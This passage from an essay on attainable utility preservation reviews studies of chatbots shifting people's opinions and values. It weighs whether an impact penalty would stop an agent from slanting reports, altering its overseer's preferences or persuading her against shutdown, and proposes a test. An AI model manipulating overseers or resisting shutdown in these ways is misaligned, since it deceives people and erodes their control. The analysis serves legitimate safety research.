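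Despite its title, the study measured participants' judgements about particular cases they had just discussed, not whether they judged new cases differently. The effect on how severely they wanted to punish the offenders was small and inconsistent. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, which would look like successful persuasion. The control ratings were stable, but they started close to the midpoint on average, so their stability doesn't rule out this drift as an explanation. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out.

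Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) provide the most direct measurement of values in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. After each of three dilemmas, participants filled in a standard questionnaire about what mattered to them. For the second dilemma only, some participants talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any values.

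People who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale compared with the control group, and its direction was similar for all three models. It had disappeared by the third dilemma, a few minutes later. The conversations took longer than reading the text, so extra thinking time may have caused part of the shift.

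This bears on Turner's question about why an agent would try to convince people of something harmful. These models were told not to promote any values, but people's priorities still shifted in a common direction. An agent can influence values without trying to, as the scheduler does when slanted reports are quicker to write. Participants' opinions of the models didn't predict whose priorities shifted, so a clinic couldn't reliably detect a shift in its manager's priorities by asking how much she trusts the scheduler.

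| Study | What the researchers measured | Immediately afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a policy, out of 100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Donation from a £1 bonus | 21 pence | No detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |
| Teng and colleagues | Immorality of discussed cases, out of 9 | 1.3 points stricter or 0.5 more lenient | 1.5 points stricter or 0.7 more lenient after two weeks |
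| Rahman and colleagues | Priority of personal over social values | 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale | No detectable effect one task later |

On this evidence, a single conversation with an AI can change people's choices and opinions, and some changes of opinion last for months. We don't yet know whether it can cause lasting changes in values. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the priorities that are active while someone makes a decision from their underlying values, which usually change over years, and their experiment tested only the active priorities. They also mention earlier research, without AI, in which a 30-minute exercise aimed at people's values still had a detectable effect four weeks later. The effects of a deliberate attempt by an AI might therefore last longer than the accidental shift they observed.

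Influencing people's choices could also change their values. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Repeated choices can then become commitments that people keep even when stopping would be better. If the scheduler persuades the manager to shorten consultations for one busy month, she may end the month believing that shorter consultations are better. None of the experiments above lasted long enough to observe this, and none studied people who supervise an AI, who might be more alert to its influence or more dependent on it for information.

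### What this means for language models

The language models in these experiments are not known to have been trained with an AUP penalty, and no developer appears to use one for its models. The results therefore show how much influence a penalty would have to counter, but not how well it would work.

Even a developer who added the penalty to a language model's training couldn't rely on the thresholds in the worked example, which apply to idealized maximizers. Turner told AXRP that limiting impact doesn't address inner alignment, which is whether training produces a system that pursues the goal its designers specified. He also doubted that maximizing an objective was the right way to think about building safe, very capable AI. By 2022 he was arguing that reward strengthens whatever a system was doing when it was rewarded but doesn't specify the system's goal, so the system may end up pursuing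 something else.

On that view, the penalty discourages certain behaviour during training, and the system may never calculate it itself. A model penalized for arguing against shutdown might learn to leave the decision to people, or it might learn only to avoid the kinds of argument that came up in training. This makes the protection against persuasion to avoid shutdown less certain. The penalty can still miss changes to the overseer's preferences, because training does not discourage a slanted report that has a penalty of zero.

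### The missing experiment

No published AUP experiment appears to have included an overseer whose preferences the agent could change. The off-switch levels contained a switch and a timetable, and SafeLife contained patterns of cells. Another level tested whether an agent would push a box irretrievably into a corner. A level with sushi on a conveyor belt, which Turner described on AXRP, came closest to testing how an agent treats people's wishes. The agent received the same reward whatever it did, and the researchers checked whether it would stop the sushi from reaching the end of the belt just to keep options open. Filan explained that people don't want an agent to stop them from doing things they like merely because doing so uses up future options. But the level fixed people's wishes in advance, so the agent couldn't change them.

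Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences changed, but they tested a different penalty. To test attainable utility preservation, researchers could put a simulated overseer in a small level, let the agent's messages change her values, and give her control of the off switch. They could then vary whether her new values affect the agent's reward, its resources or its chance of shutdown, and compare one-step penalties with rollouts. If the analysis of the clinic is right, an agent with an own-reward penalty should change her values whenever doing so saves it a little effort and doesn't affect its prospects, however high λ is. The experiment would show whether the penalty behaves as the formula implies, but measuring how easily a real overseer's values change would still require following people for months as they work with an AI.
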